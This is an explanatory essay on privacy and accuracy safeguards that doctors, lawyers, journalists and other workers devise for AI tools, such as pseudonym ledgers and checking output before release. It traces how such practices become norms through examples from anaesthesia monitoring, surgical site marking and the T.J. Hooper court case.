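# Safeguards for AI use invented by doctors, lawyers and journalists, and how they become norms

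## What practitioner-invented safeguards are and how they become norms

People who use AI tools at work often make their own rules for using them safely before anyone else gives them any. In 2023, a sales and marketing lead at a Kenyan company that imports and distributes goods was answering most emails with the help of ChatGPT. The sales lead, who is dyslexic, gained a professional advantage from the tool's polished English, but kept monthly sales figures and other critical data out of ChatGPT. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports the case from interviews at small firms in Kenya and Nigeria, where AI mostly arrived through workers' own experiments rather than a company programme.

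A rule like this is a practitioner-invented safeguard, a protective practice that people devise while using a tool in their work, before its maker or any authority requires it. Doctors, lawyers and journalists have particular reason to devise such rules because they keep other people's secrets and are personally responsible for what they sign. Some rules are only ever used by the person who made them, while others spread through a profession and end up in ethics guidance, court procedure, regulation or the software itself.

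A safety feature that an AI company builds in, such as a model's refusal to answer certain questions, does not count as a practitioner-invented safeguard, because the user did not design it. An employer's policy does not count either, though it may record what staff already do. Workarounds that only save time are also excluded, but the same action can be a convenience or a safeguard, depending on its purpose. One Nigerian trainer whom Abdulhamid and colleagues interviewed switched to Microsoft's Bing for convenience, because it supplied better pictures for slides. A financial consultant switched between tools as a safeguard, giving the same prompt to three of them and comparing the answers in case one was wrong. Similar tools can share the same blind spots, as the researchers point out, so agreement between them is at best a hint about where to look.

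Many workers have no policy to follow. In *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a survey of 224 people who use ChatGPT at work, 121 belonged to organisations without one, and only 43 reported an explicit ban on putting personal information into prompts. The rules that people make for themselves can rest on mistaken beliefs. Ninety per cent of respondents wrongly believed that their personal information would be anonymised, although the privacy policies mention this only as a possibility. People who believe this have little reason to remove names from their prompts. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) summarises a qualitative study from 2023 with similar findings. There were hardly any formal policies, and employees had their own strategies for withholding sensitive data but a poor understanding of the risks.

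Few of these practices have settled names. "Pseudonym ledger" and "workflow air-gap" are descriptive labels, not terms practitioners use. A pseudonym ledger is a private table that links the false names a user gives an AI system to the real ones, so the user can restore the real names in the answer. Students in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) described the first half of this, replacing details with a placeholder or invented data, and the researchers grouped their accounts into "retracting", "faking" and "generalizing". A workflow air-gap is a deliberate separation between AI tools and confidential material. It can be physical, such as a computer with no network connection (the original meaning of "air gap" in computer security), or procedural, meaning a rule about what may go where, as the Kenyan sales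 lead had.

### Checks before release in Kenyan and Nigerian firms

Abdulhamid and colleagues at Microsoft Research Africa spoke to 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses between July and October 2023. Eighteen were in Kenya and nine in Nigeria, and seven of those in Kenya worked at one law firm. All of them used generative AI for work at least three times a week. Their effort went into making drafts defensible before sending them to clients, which the researchers call release work. Drafting itself was rarely the hard part.

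At the law firm this was a team effort. A partner said a librarian checked legislation against the official Gazette and with the government printers for changes by Parliament, and told the lawyers to treat AI output as a starting point and go back to the statutes. Other release work involved fixing problems afterward. The sales lead found that ChatGPT's answers often looked right but its links led to missing pages, and had to find real sources to defend the claims. Some workers also decided in advance what they would never hand over to AI. A research and development lead at a printing firm was happy for AI to look for correlations that people had missed, but not to make any financial decisions.

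The time savings that workers reported were useful only if they could also check the work before the deadline. One financial consultant said that two hours' work now took thirty or forty minutes. Twelve of the 27 workers were owners or founders, so the person checking the work often stood to lose the client if it was wrong.

These are self-reports from workers committed enough to use the tools several times a week, and the researchers did not measure how many errors the checks caught or missed. The finding about timing is more solid. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people in a printing firm, a law office and an import business had each worked out ways to stop bad output from reaching clients. One person can do release work alone, which makes it quick to invent but also means that colleagues may never notice it.

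### From private habit to norm

A safeguard can pass through several stages. Someone invents it, others adopt it, and it is then codified, meaning that it is written into professional guidance, a court rule, a regulation or a product. It may later decay as people stop following it, or an authority may repeal it. The order is not fixed. After one bad case, a judge can turn a practice followed by a few careful people into a rule for everyone before it has spread much.

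The four routes to codification differ in their reach. Professional guidance works mostly by persuasion, though a disciplinary body can later cite it. A court rule binds anyone who files in that court. Regulation can cover a whole industry, but a later government can reverse it. A change to a product's design affects every user, including people who have never heard of the problem, but the company can quietly undo it.

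Political scientists who study how states come to share norms, such as women's suffrage or the protection of medics in war, describe a life cycle that helps to explain the earlier stages. They use "norm" to mean behaviour that people feel they ought to follow, as shown by the excuses they offer when they don't. First, norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about proper conduct, try to persuade a critical mass of others, usually through an organisation. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker shaken by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found the body that became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and through it promoted the first Geneva Convention. Many norms never win enough support to reach a tipping point. Those that do enter a norm cascade, in which others adopt the norm because they feel pressure to conform, want legitimacy or want to think well of themselves.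 Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm.

By this account, the Kenyan sales lead had a rule but no platform and nobody to persuade. A medical society, a bar association or a newsroom's standards editor could supply a platform and an audience. The account fits workplaces less well in one respect, because much AI use at work is hidden, while states adopt suffrage laws in public, where other states can see and copy them.

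In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) studied how knowledge workers hide their use of AI. They interviewed 19 workers between December 2024 and January 2025, including a trainee solicitor, an accountant, a cybersecurity engineer and several academics. They recruited through the research platform Prolific and excluded anyone whose employer banned the tools. Most participants valued the tips they picked up from colleagues. They also valued being able to remove the signs of AI from their own work, which leaves colleagues with less to learn from.

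The researchers separate two motives for removing those signs, concealment and critique. Workers conceal their AI use because of stigma. The trainee solicitor kept quiet around older colleagues who thought that lawyers should look things up in books. The cybersecurity engineer would not admit to daily use while her employer's policies were still in draft, and believed that everyone around her was doing the same. In critique, the worker rewrites the output because it is not good enough, and takes some pride in knowing why. Reputation can matter too. A social media manager who used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula did not tell her how he had done it, and told the interviewer, "She thought I was a genius."

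One exception supports the general point. A software architect's team routinely discussed AI in its weekly meetings, where he picked up the idea of using Microsoft's Copilot for unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on pieces of code. Open discussion allowed a checking practice to pass from one person to another. Such openness may be less common than silence. Xia and colleagues cite survey evidence that 53% of employees do not tell their employers that they use generative AI.

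Their interviews were about skill with AI in general, so applying them to safeguards requires a small inference. A lawyer cannot show a colleague how to strip client names out of a prompt without admitting to writing prompts. If the firm has no policy, or only a draft, the lawyer is safer saying nothing, and colleagues must each invent the same protection or go without. The people drafting the policy also cannot write down a practice they have never seen. Checks on output may spread more easily than protections on input, because catching an error makes a person look like an expert, while nobody gets credit for keeping a name out of a chatbot. This is a guess that 19 interviews cannot settle.

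### How custom becomes a legal duty

Courts can require a safeguard before it becomes the norm. When someone sues a professional for negligence, the court asks whether the professional met the standard of care, the level of caution it expects of a competent member of the trade. The usual evidence is custom, meaning what others in the trade do. But hardly anyone uses a new safeguard at first, so a professional who ignores it can truthfully say that most colleagues ignore it too. The standard treatment of this problem is an American case about radios and coal barges.

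Coxe, the trial judge, set out the facts in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*. In March 1928 the tugs T. J. Hooper and Montrose left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges loaded with coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in good weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale hit them the next day near Atlantic City, and on 10 March the last barge of each tow sank. Four other tugs with similar tows had set out the same afternoon and had gone into the breakwater. Three of their masters testified, and each had received weather reports by radio. The government broadcast forecasts from Arlington twice a day.

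The Hooper and the Montrose also had radios on board, but the sets were the masters' own, one was home-made, and neither worked properly. The tug owner had not supplied them and did not supervise them. The radios were therefore safeguards that practitioners had brought to work themselves, and, as tends to happen with such safeguards, nobody else was responsible for maintaining them. Both masters conceded that a warning would probably have sent them into shelter.

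No statute required tugs of this kind to carry a radio receiver. Coxe still held the owner liable because he found that the use of radio was almost a universal practice on coastwise tugs. One master had put the figure at 90 per cent. This is the cautious way to establish a legal duty, because the custom already exists when the court imposes the duty.

The owner appealed and lost, but on different reasoning. Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, denied that there was any general custom, because only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios and the rest relied on their crews. The judges seem to have disagreed largely because the trial judge counted tugs whose masters owned radios, while Hand counted only those whose owners supplied them. Hand held that the lack of a custom did not excuse the owner. Reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, he wrote, but a whole trade "may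 have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so the courts, not the trade, must in the end decide what caution requires.

Hand had practical reasons for thinking that caution required a radio. A suitable set was cheap, and reasonably reliable if someone maintained it. A tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges could barely manoeuvre once a storm arrived, and its master had no other way to learn what the forecasters knew. Hand also gave weight to the masters who had taken shelter, because they were impartial experts who had formed their opinion in the same conditions and acted on it. The practice of a careful minority thus became evidence against everyone else, particularly an owner who had left the matter to the staff.

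The ruling has limits as a way of making norms. It came after two barges had sunk, and the owner was liable only because a working radio would have prevented the loss. Strictly, it concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy. But later courts have cited Hand in cases about cigarettes and airlines, and in 1998 a Vermont court cited him alongside *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 medical case from Washington State. In *Helling*, the court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under forty a routine pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession's standard practice did not call for one at that age. The decision was unusual because courts have mostly let doctors' own practice set the legal standard. People who can change that practice from inside the profession therefore have a good deal of influence over the standard.

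## Two medical safeguards from before AI: anaesthesia monitoring and surgical site marking

In 1985 anaesthetists at Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals changed their specialty's standard by writing down how patients should be monitored. A decade later, orthopaedic surgeons in Canada and then the United States campaigned for surgeons to initial the surgical site on a patient's skin before cutting. Both practices spread across American hospitals, and researchers have had time to check whether they reduced harm to patients.

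### The Harvard monitoring standards

Many patients under general anaesthetic cannot breathe for themselves, so the anaesthetist puts a tube into the windpipe. If the tube goes into the gullet instead and nobody notices, the patient can die or suffer brain damage within minutes. For a long time anaesthetists watched for this mainly by looking at the patient's colour. Hannenberg (2021), in *Takuo Aoyagi, Ph.D., American Society of Anesthesiologists Honorary Member*, recalls dutifully writing "BRB", for bright red blood, where anaesthetists now record an oxygen reading. Anaesthetists at the time knew that colour was unreliable but had nothing better.

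Anaesthetists' attention could also lapse. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) describes the old habit of looking around every five minutes or so, writing down the vital signs and, for some, going back to the crossword. Into the 1980s, a few anaesthetists still left patients on a ventilator while they took a break.

In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3% of Harvard's medical faculty but accounted for more than 12% of its malpractice payouts. James Holzer, who ran loss prevention at Harvard's insurer, asked the hospitals' chiefs of anaesthesia to deal with the causes. Jeffrey Cooper, a researcher on anaesthetic accidents, described what followed in *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, a letter to the trade magazine PSQH. The chiefs appointed a committee that included Cooper and was chaired by the anaesthetist John Eichhorn,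 at a time when insurers and doctors' organisations mostly fought claims in court and lobbied for limits on payouts. The insurer gave the committee access to its closed claims, in which failure to monitor the patient was the most important common problem.

The insurer thus supplied the question and the data, and practitioners wrote the answer. Gravenstein (1986), in *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??*, reproduced most of the text, which the department adopted in March 1985 and revised that July. It required the anaesthetist to:

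- measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes;
- keep the heart's electrical trace on display from the start of the anaesthetic until the patient was ready to leave;
- monitor breathing and circulation continuously, using at least one listed method for each, such as listening to breath sounds or feeling a pulse;
- use an alarm that would sound if any part of the breathing system came loose from a ventilator;
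- measure the oxygen in the breathing system, with an alarm for low levels;
- have a means of taking the patient's temperature within reach.

*Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) also required the anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout. Several requirements had exceptions for when they were clinically impractical.

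Most anaesthetists were already doing most of this. According to Cooper, the committee wanted rules that colleagues would accept, to establish that there could be rules at all. It therefore left out the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Some members wanted to require it, and the argument nearly split the committee. The abstract of *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the department expected resistance and met none, which is less surprising given that the committee had left out the oximeter.

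The committee was bolder about the rules' legal status, calling them standards rather than guidelines so that an anaesthetist who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient could expect to lose in court. The profession thus wrote its own standard of care instead of waiting for a judge to set one after an accident.

### How insurers helped the standards to spread

Eichhorn was secretary of the standards committee of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). He brought it the Harvard text before publication, and the ASA adopted an expanded version in October 1986. By Eichhorn's account, the vote was easy because most American practitioners already followed their own versions of the rules. The ASA only "encouraged" pulse oximetry and capnography, which measures the carbon dioxide in a patient's breath and so can reveal a tube in the wrong place. According to a contemporary report in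 the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), the ASA did not require them because the equipment was expensive and the committee had doubts about its consistency and about whether manufacturers could meet demand.

Oximetry became mandatory in 1989, but its use had already spread. Hannenberg points to malpractice claims in which oximeter use rose almost vertically between 1985 and 1988. The devices were easy to use, and their tone changed pitch with the patient's oxygen level, so the anaesthetist could hear a drop while looking elsewhere. The specialty was also under public pressure after a 1982 television documentary about anaesthetic deaths.

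Gravenstein had noticed another reason such rules spread. Writing before the ASA vote, he warned that readers would "search in vain" for scientific evidence that any set of monitoring rules helped the average patient. He expected the rules to spread anyway, because critics would ask anaesthetists who ignored the rules whether following them could hurt, and then whether it might help. An anaesthetist who conceded that it might help would have taken the first step towards adopting them.

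Insurers also gave anaesthetists a financial reason to follow the standards. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes a deal between the Massachusetts anaesthetists' society and a state-controlled insurer, which the state insurance commissioner approved in 1987. Anaesthetists who followed the ASA standards, and also used oximetry and capnography where appropriate, got 15% or 20% off their premiums, depending on the type of policy. The insurer also moved anaesthetists into lower risk classes as claims fell. Their basic annual premium, before the discount, dropped from $24,268 to $17,219 by July 1990.

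The deal rewarded oximetry two years before the ASA required it. Similar discounts followed elsewhere, reaching 25% in Kansas and Texas, and a Louisiana insurer made oximeters compulsory in 1990. Another large insurer, St. Paul, used restrictive policy clauses as well as discounts. Insurers were well placed to promote safeguards because they pay for accidents and have files from many hospitals, while a single hospital sees few disasters. They can also act on a measure that will probably work, without waiting for proof.

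### Whether monitoring prevented accidents

The main evidence for the Harvard standards is a count that Eichhorn published in 1989. He found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia among 1,001,000 relatively healthy patients at the nine Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Eight of the 11 were preventable failures of ventilation or oxygen supply, according to Islam and Auerbach's *Chapter 24. The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, part of an evidence review for the US government. Only one of those eight happened after the standards came in.

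The drop from seven accidents before mid-1985 to one afterwards was not statistically significant. The earlier period was about three times as long, so if the standards had done nothing and the number of operations had stayed roughly constant, about two of the eight accidents would be expected in the later period. Under those assumptions, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing one or none.

*APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology* (Eichhorn, 2024) reports that the single later accident came only a month after the standards took effect, so it could arguably be counted with the earlier period. Even then, chance would produce a split of eight accidents before and none after about 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The hospitals also acted because their losses were high, and better years tend to follow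 unusually bad ones whatever anyone does. A later review by Eichhorn covered more patients and found a more than fivefold reduction in catastrophic accidents, but it also compared an earlier period with a later one.

Claims at the Massachusetts insurer also suggest a benefit. The insurer had averaged six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. It received six in the second half of 1987, none of them against anaesthetists in the discount scheme, and none at all between January 1988 and March 1989. But participants had chosen to join the scheme and may already have been more careful, and claims can arrive years after an injury.

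A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. In 1993 Moller and a team in Denmark published one with 20,802 surgical patients, half of whom had a pulse oximeter during the operation and in the recovery room. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, a Cochrane review (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014), gives the main results.

| Outcome | With oximeter | Without oximeter |
| --- | --- | --- |
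| Staff detected low blood oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Death in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly due to anaesthesia | 3 | 4 |

The first row mostly reflects detection. Staff without an oximeter relied on observation and blood tests, and presumably missed most of the episodes. Staff with one also acted on its readings, giving more oxygen and more naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. They recorded signs of reduced blood supply to the heart during surgery in 12 monitored patients, compared with 26 unmonitored ones, but complications and deaths did not fall overall. Pedersen and colleagues infer that raising oxygen from marginal to satisfactory levels probably makes little difference to how patients fare.

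Yet 18% of the anaesthetists in the trial said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80% felt more secure with one. Practitioners' confidence in a safeguard is therefore weak evidence that it changes outcomes, though some of the 18% may have been right about their own cases.

Defenders of monitoring reply that the trial was too small to detect the disasters the devices are meant to prevent. Eichhorn argues that no trial could be large enough, and that leaving a control group unmonitored would be unethical anyway. Hannenberg compares oximeters to parachutes, which people also consider essential without a randomised trial.

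The arithmetic supports them. Before the standards, Harvard had roughly one preventable catastrophe per 100,000 operations. At that rate, you would expect about 0.1 catastrophes among the 10,490 Danish patients without oximeters, and a trial would need about a million patients in its control group to expect ten. But the Danish trial was big enough to detect a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, so it counts against any large benefit for ordinary patients. Catastrophes are so rare that the trial can't show whether monitoring prevents them, and that rarity also weakens the evidence from Eichhorn's count.

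The trial did not test the Harvard standards, because they did not require an oximeter. They mainly required an anaesthetist to stay in the room and keep checking the patient, and nobody is likely to run a trial in which some patients go without that.

Eichhorn treats the fall in insurance premiums as a form of proof, on the grounds that actuaries don't cut premiums out of charity. Premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991, but part of the fall had nothing to do with anaesthesia. Holzer (1989), in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, reported a 33% drop in one year, which included a cut for every specialty. He also reported that anaesthetists had moved to a risk class that paid half as much as their old one. This is stronger evidence, because it means they had become cheaper to insure relative to other doctors. Holzer credited the profession's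 safety work, but admitted that he spoke "without benefit of scientific analysis".

Anaesthesia probably did become safer, but much else was changing too. *ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity* (Eichhorn, 1990) reports on a 1989 panel about what had made anaesthesia safer. Speakers made the case for better drugs, training and recruits, as well as monitors. One clinician doubted there were any real data on outcomes. Frederick Cheney, assigned to speak for the standards, thought the publicity around them had done more than the standards themselves.

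Studies of malpractice claims do not settle whether monitoring prevents injuries. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), reviewers examined 1,175 claims and judged whether extra monitoring could have prevented the injury. They knew how each case had ended, and they could consider devices that did not exist when it happened. Hannenberg contrasts their conclusion in favour of monitoring with a later analysis of claims from 1975 to 2000. The share involving death or brain damage fell over those years, but the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of oximetry and capnography.

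### Signing the operation site

Surgeons sometimes operate on the wrong knee, the wrong side or the wrong patient. To prevent this, the Canadian Orthopaedic Association ran a campaign from 1994 to 1996 under the slogan "Operate through your initials". The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons modelled its 1998 "Sign your Site" programme on it, according to *Chapter 43. Prevention of Misidentifications*, from the same US government review. Neither body invented the practice of signing the surgical site. *Surgeons urged to sign patients to avoid surgery on the wrong site* (1999) notes that the idea had been around for a while and gained attention after notorious cases reached the media.

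Insurers' files mattered here as well. *New campaign targets operative site identification* reports that an association of malpractice insurers counted 225 wrong-site claims in orthopaedics between 1985 and 1995, compared with 106 in all other surgical specialties combined. These claims were hard to defend, with 84% ending in a payout, compared with 30% of other orthopaedic claims (APSF, 1999).

Site marking needs only a pen. Before the operation, the surgeon asks the patient to point to the correct site, initials it in permanent ink and later cuts through or beside the initials. Some surgeons preferred to write "no" on the other leg. *Confirm correct site, then apply your John Hancock* explains that this is worse because surgical drapes cover the other leg and hide the warning. There was less agreement about who should mark the site. The American campaign's task force reportedly thought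 that a nurse or even the patient could do it, while others insisted on the surgeon, so that one person would be responsible for the check.

Signing the surgical site spread more slowly than the oximeter, although it cost almost nothing. The Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most American hospitals, issued alerts on wrong-site surgery in August 1998 and December 2001. Its president, Dennis O'Leary, complained in *Once more, with feeling* of a "lack of sense of urgency", though he did not think surgeons were actively resisting.

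One likely reason is that an oximeter gives the anaesthetist useful information in every operation, while a signature guards against a mistake that most surgeons do not expect to make. The orthopaedic academy estimated that a surgeon had a one in four chance of making that mistake over a 35-year career, according to LER Magazine.

In July 2004 the Joint Commission made a fuller version, the Universal Protocol, compulsory for the hospitals it accredits. Staff check the patient's identity, the procedure and the site against the records. Someone then marks the site, and just before the first cut the whole team stops for a "time-out" to confirm the patient, procedure and site.

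The evidence on whether wrong-site surgery fell is poor. The Canadian association reported that known claims had "dropped dramatically" after its campaign, but it was assessing its own work. In the United States, *Wrong Site Surgery*, a 2002 article from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, stated that the number of cases had risen every year since the mid-1990s, though publicity may just have led more hospitals to report them.

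Wrong-site surgery is also rare, which is part of why it is hard to tell whether signing the site helps. A 2006 study led by the surgeon Mary Kwaan, using a large malpractice insurer's records from 1985 to 2004, found 25 wrong-site operations outside the spine among 2.8 million, or about one in 113,000. At that rate, a hospital performing 20,000 operations a year would see one case every five to six years on average, too few to judge from its own records whether signing helped. Kwaan's team judged that the Universal Protocol might have prevented eight of the 13 cases for which it had usable medical records.

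In 2010 a team led by the Denver surgeon Philip Stahel examined errors that doctors had reported to a Colorado malpractice insurer between 2002 and mid-2008. They found 107 wrong-site and 25 wrong-patient procedures, and concluded that such errors remained frequent in the era of the Universal Protocol. Because reporting was voluntary, the totals depend on doctors' willingness to report errors as well as on how often they made them.

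In 72% of the wrong-site cases, the team had not held a time-out. Some of those operations took place before the rule existed, but the figure suggests that many teams went without the check when they most needed it. It does not prove that time-outs would have prevented the errors, because hurried teams may both skip time-outs and make more mistakes, and the study did not measure how often teams skipped them when nothing went wrong.

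Neither wide adoption nor legal force shows that a safeguard works. The ASA made oximetry mandatory four years before the results of the Danish trial came out, and the Joint Commission imposed the Universal Protocol without a trial showing that it reduced wrong-site surgery.

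## Replacing names before prompting and keeping the key

A pseudonym ledger is a private table that matches false names to real ones. Like marking an operation site, keeping one needs almost no equipment. Nobody campaigned for the practice, and it has no known inventor. Clinical researchers and journalists kept such tables before chatbots existed, and people who use AI at work seem to have made rougher versions of their own.

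### The procedure, with an invented client file

*A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs* (2025) breaks the automated form into three operations: detecting the details to replace, generating replacements and swapping them in. The same three then run in reverse on the answer. Someone working by hand would do roughly this:

1. List every detail that points to a person, including employers, places, dates and case numbers as well as names.
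2. Give each detail a stand-in and use the same one throughout. Initials are a poor choice because they come from the real name.
3. Save the table where the AI tool cannot read it, such as in a notebook or an encrypted file.
4. Search the altered text for every real name in the table, then reread it as a stranger with a search engine would.
5. Prompt with the altered text only.
6. Restore the real names in the answer, outside the AI tool, and look for stand-ins that the model has changed or made up.

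Suppose an employment lawyer wants help with a letter, and the client's file reads:

> Helen Marsh was head keeper at Aldermoor Zoo until its director, Tom Reyes, dismissed her on 3 March 2025. Two weeks earlier she had told the council that a snow leopard had escaped through a gate Reyes had refused to repair. Marsh wants £40,000 to settle. The zoo has offered £15,000.

The ledger has four entries.

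| Real detail | Stand-in |
| --- | --- |
| Helen Marsh, Marsh | CLIENT-1 |
| Aldermoor Zoo, the zoo | EMPLOYER-1 |
| Tom Reyes, Reyes | DIRECTOR-1 |
| 3 March 2025 | DATE-1 |

The lawyer sends this version:

> CLIENT-1 was head keeper at EMPLOYER-1 until DIRECTOR-1 dismissed her on DATE-1. Two weeks earlier she had told the council that a snow leopard had escaped through a gate DIRECTOR-1 had refused to repair. CLIENT-1 wants £40,000 to settle, and EMPLOYER-1 has offered £15,000.

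The lawyer left the sums unchanged because the model has to compare them, and kept "two weeks earlier" because the gap between the complaint and the dismissal matters to the case. If the model drafts a sentence about DIRECTOR-1 dismissing CLIENT-1, the lawyer can restore both names with find-and-replace in a word processor.

Even with every name removed, the client is easy to identify. Few zoos lose a snow leopard, the local paper would have covered it, and the zoo's website probably named its head keeper. The lawyer could instead write that an employee had reported a serious safety failure to the local authority. That keeps the legal point that an employer may have punished someone for reporting a danger. But the strength of the claim may depend on how great the danger was, so the vaguer prompt may produce a weaker letter.

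Real files also contain details that, like the snow leopard, can identify someone without naming them. Bienati, in *Pseudollm*, describes a job applicant who had written a master's thesis on a nearly extinct mayfly, *Prosopistoma pennigerum*. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool for masking personal details, hid the rivers and countries in the applicant's letter but left the insect's name, which was enough to identify the applicant. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes the same problem in children's cancer records, where a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a patient after every standard identifier has been removed.

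### How 24 professionals disguised their prompts

The best first-hand account of such disguises is in *I Always Felt that Something Was Wrong* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 24 professionals in Chinese, including two lawyers, two court clerks, a surgeon, a nurse, a journalist and seven people in finance, tax and auditing. All had at least three years' experience and had used AI tools in their work, such as the Chinese chatbots Kimi and Wenxinyiyan. A shorter paper, *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (Hu, Yao and Lu, 2025), adds that the researchers recruited them by word of mouth between July and September 2024.

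Fourteen of the 24 participants deliberately misrepresented information in their prompts, and five limited the detail they gave. Only five used pseudonyms, and four mixed fact with fiction. Hu and colleagues give both as examples of misrepresentation, so these people are presumably among the fourteen. The counts do not show how many of the pseudonym users kept a written key. Someone who changes one name in a short email can remember it without one.

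Some participants hid more than names. A chemist who used AI to polish academic prose first deleted the keywords, the experimental results and the main arguments. A lecturer worried about what she called "hint information", because her field was so small that peers might recognise the work from its context.

Few of them could tell whether any of this helped. Thirteen found it hard to know which safety measures to take or why. The journalist said that "the whole process is invisible", so he did not know where his input went or who would see it. A financial analyst found the limits clearer with cloud storage, because her employer banned uploading certain files and she knew which button not to press. A chatbot conversation has no such button, so she was unsure what she could share.

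Hu and colleagues also warn that a heavily distorted prompt may get a worse answer, although they did not measure this. A software developer worried about time, saying that a tool meant to reduce his workload would add to it if he had to keep filtering information.

Several participants improvised similar protections with little guidance. The sample is small, and the researchers chose people in heavily regulated jobs, so the counts cannot show how common disguised prompts are among professionals generally.

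### What the disguise costs

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) measured how much answer quality falls when numbered placeholders replace names and other details. The researchers gave five models eleven standard tests, once in the original wording and once with placeholders, and restored the originals before marking. Most scores fell by a few points. GPT-4o mini's score dropped from 0.88 to 0.83 on medical exam questions, and from 0.80 to 0.32 on a test that required models to combine facts from several supplied documents. The larger drop is worrying for anyone who wants a summary of a long case file.

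Consistent placeholders worked much better than identical redaction marks. On multi-step reasoning problems, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when the software replaced names with numbered placeholders, 0.58 when it used general categories, and 0.52 when it used the same redaction mark for everything. With identical marks, a model cannot tell whether two sentences are about the same person. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference.

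Part of the loss came from masking words that didn't need it. The software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses, and hid two exchange rates in a question about whether the euro had risen. A careful person would have left these in, so making the ledger by hand may reduce the loss. The models date from 2024, and the figures may not hold for current ones. Newer models will not necessarily do better, though, since the more capable models in the study tended to lose more.

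Software saves users from swapping names by hand, but it misses some. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested existing open tools on artificial contracts, letters and medical summaries. The best tool left at least one sensitive value fully visible in 58% of 1,000 UK English documents. It sometimes masked a person's full name but missed their name in the signature, or a short form such as a title and surname.

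The failure rate is this high partly because the UK documents contained about 26 sensitive values each. A tool that caught 97% of values, with its misses spread at random, would still miss at least one value in 55% of such documents. Beskorovainyi had also added typos and odd number formats to many documents, and the failure rate was 38% on the documents without these changes.

Beskorovainyi's own tool left a whole value visible in only 0.2% of the UK documents, but it was built on documents from the same generator and not tested on real ones. Restoring the names in English failed only once across 760 answers from two small models. The models sometimes invented placeholders, often for an organisation that the document had not named. The ledger has no entry for these, so the user has to spot and remove them. Russian was harder because surnames change their endings, and with the worse of the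 two models the tool restored only 94.6% of name placeholders correctly.

### Trial registers, leaked files and privacy law

Clinical trials have long used the same arrangement. In 1996 drug regulators and manufacturers from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a guideline for good clinical practice, under which doctors report on patients to the drug company by code number. The doctors keep a confidential list matching the codes to names, which they may need to find a patient quickly if the drug turns out to be dangerous.

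The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists gave each person and company in its Offshore Leaks investigation a unique code, according to *How Data Journalists Can Use Anonymization to Protect Privacy*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The codes let reporters trace links between documents even where the names did not match. The guide also reports that in 2016 BuzzFeed published the anonymised data behind its investigation of fraud in professional tennis, but a group of undergraduates used public data to identify the players.

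Using the same pseudonym for a person throughout helps a model follow the story, but it also helps outsiders identify that person, because each reuse gives them another fact to connect to the same individual.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, already allowed hospitals to keep a key before ChatGPT appeared. A hospital that has removed identifiers from a record may attach a code that lets it identify the patient later. It must not derive the code from information about the patient, which rules out initials, and it must not disclose the method of re-identification.

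Article 4(5) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, defines pseudonymisation in similar terms. Nobody should be able to link the data to a particular person without additional information, which its holder must keep separately and protect. The GDPR gives pseudonymisation as an example of a suitable security measure but does not require it in every case. The holder of the key must still treat pseudonymised data as personal data.

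In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on doing this well. It advised organisations to decide first who they want to hide people's identities from, and then to consider what those recipients could find out from other sources. Changing the name is not enough if a combination of details, such as age and occupation, could identify the person. A user with a ledger would therefore have to consider what the AI company, among others, could work out.

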